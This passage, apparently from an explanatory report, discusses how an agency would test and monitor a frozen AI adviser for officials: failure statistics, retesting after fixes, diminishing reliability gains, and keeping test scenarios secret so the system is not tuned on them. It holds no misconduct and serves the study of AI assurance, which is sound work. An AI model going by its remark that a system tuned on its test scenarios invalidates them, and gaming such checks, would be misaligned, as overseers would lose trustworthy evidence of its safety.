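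During limited use, reviewers should check every recommendation, including those the officials rejected, because counting only the failures that caused harm would make the adviser look safer than it is. An adviser exactly at the limit of 1 in 400 would have a 39% chance of at least one failure in 200 requests, but only a 9% chance of two or more. Two failures are therefore fairly strong evidence that the adviser fails more often than the limit allows, but even one is a reason to suspend it and investigate. Officials would work without a model during the suspension.

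Any change to the frozen system, even a repair, means testing it again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault may introduce another, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is a long run without failures. For example, a vector rebuilt to handle false warnings might do worse on border clashes. The agency would also need new scenarios, because it would have used the old ones to find the fault.

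As developers fix faults, further gains in reliability take longer and longer to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the average time the program could be expected to run before its next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. The faults that caused frequent failures had mostly shown up early, and the remaining ones took longer to find.

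A new model needs the full programme too, even if the agency builds its vector by the same method as before. Littlewood and Strigini consider how far a record of success with one development method should raise confidence in the next product. Starting with no opinion, someone who has seen it succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect the next success with probability

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the method had produced acceptable advisers from four models in a row, the probability of success with a fifth would be 5/6, or about 83%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new case is similar to the old ones.

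The simulation could be quick to repeat. Its 37,000 runs need no human grading if experts have already marked the options, and the agency could reuse the scenarios if it had kept them secret and nobody had tuned the system on them. But the silent trial would take another year. An agency that wanted to switch models every few months, as the Pentagon wants to, would have to replace each adviser before its testing ended.
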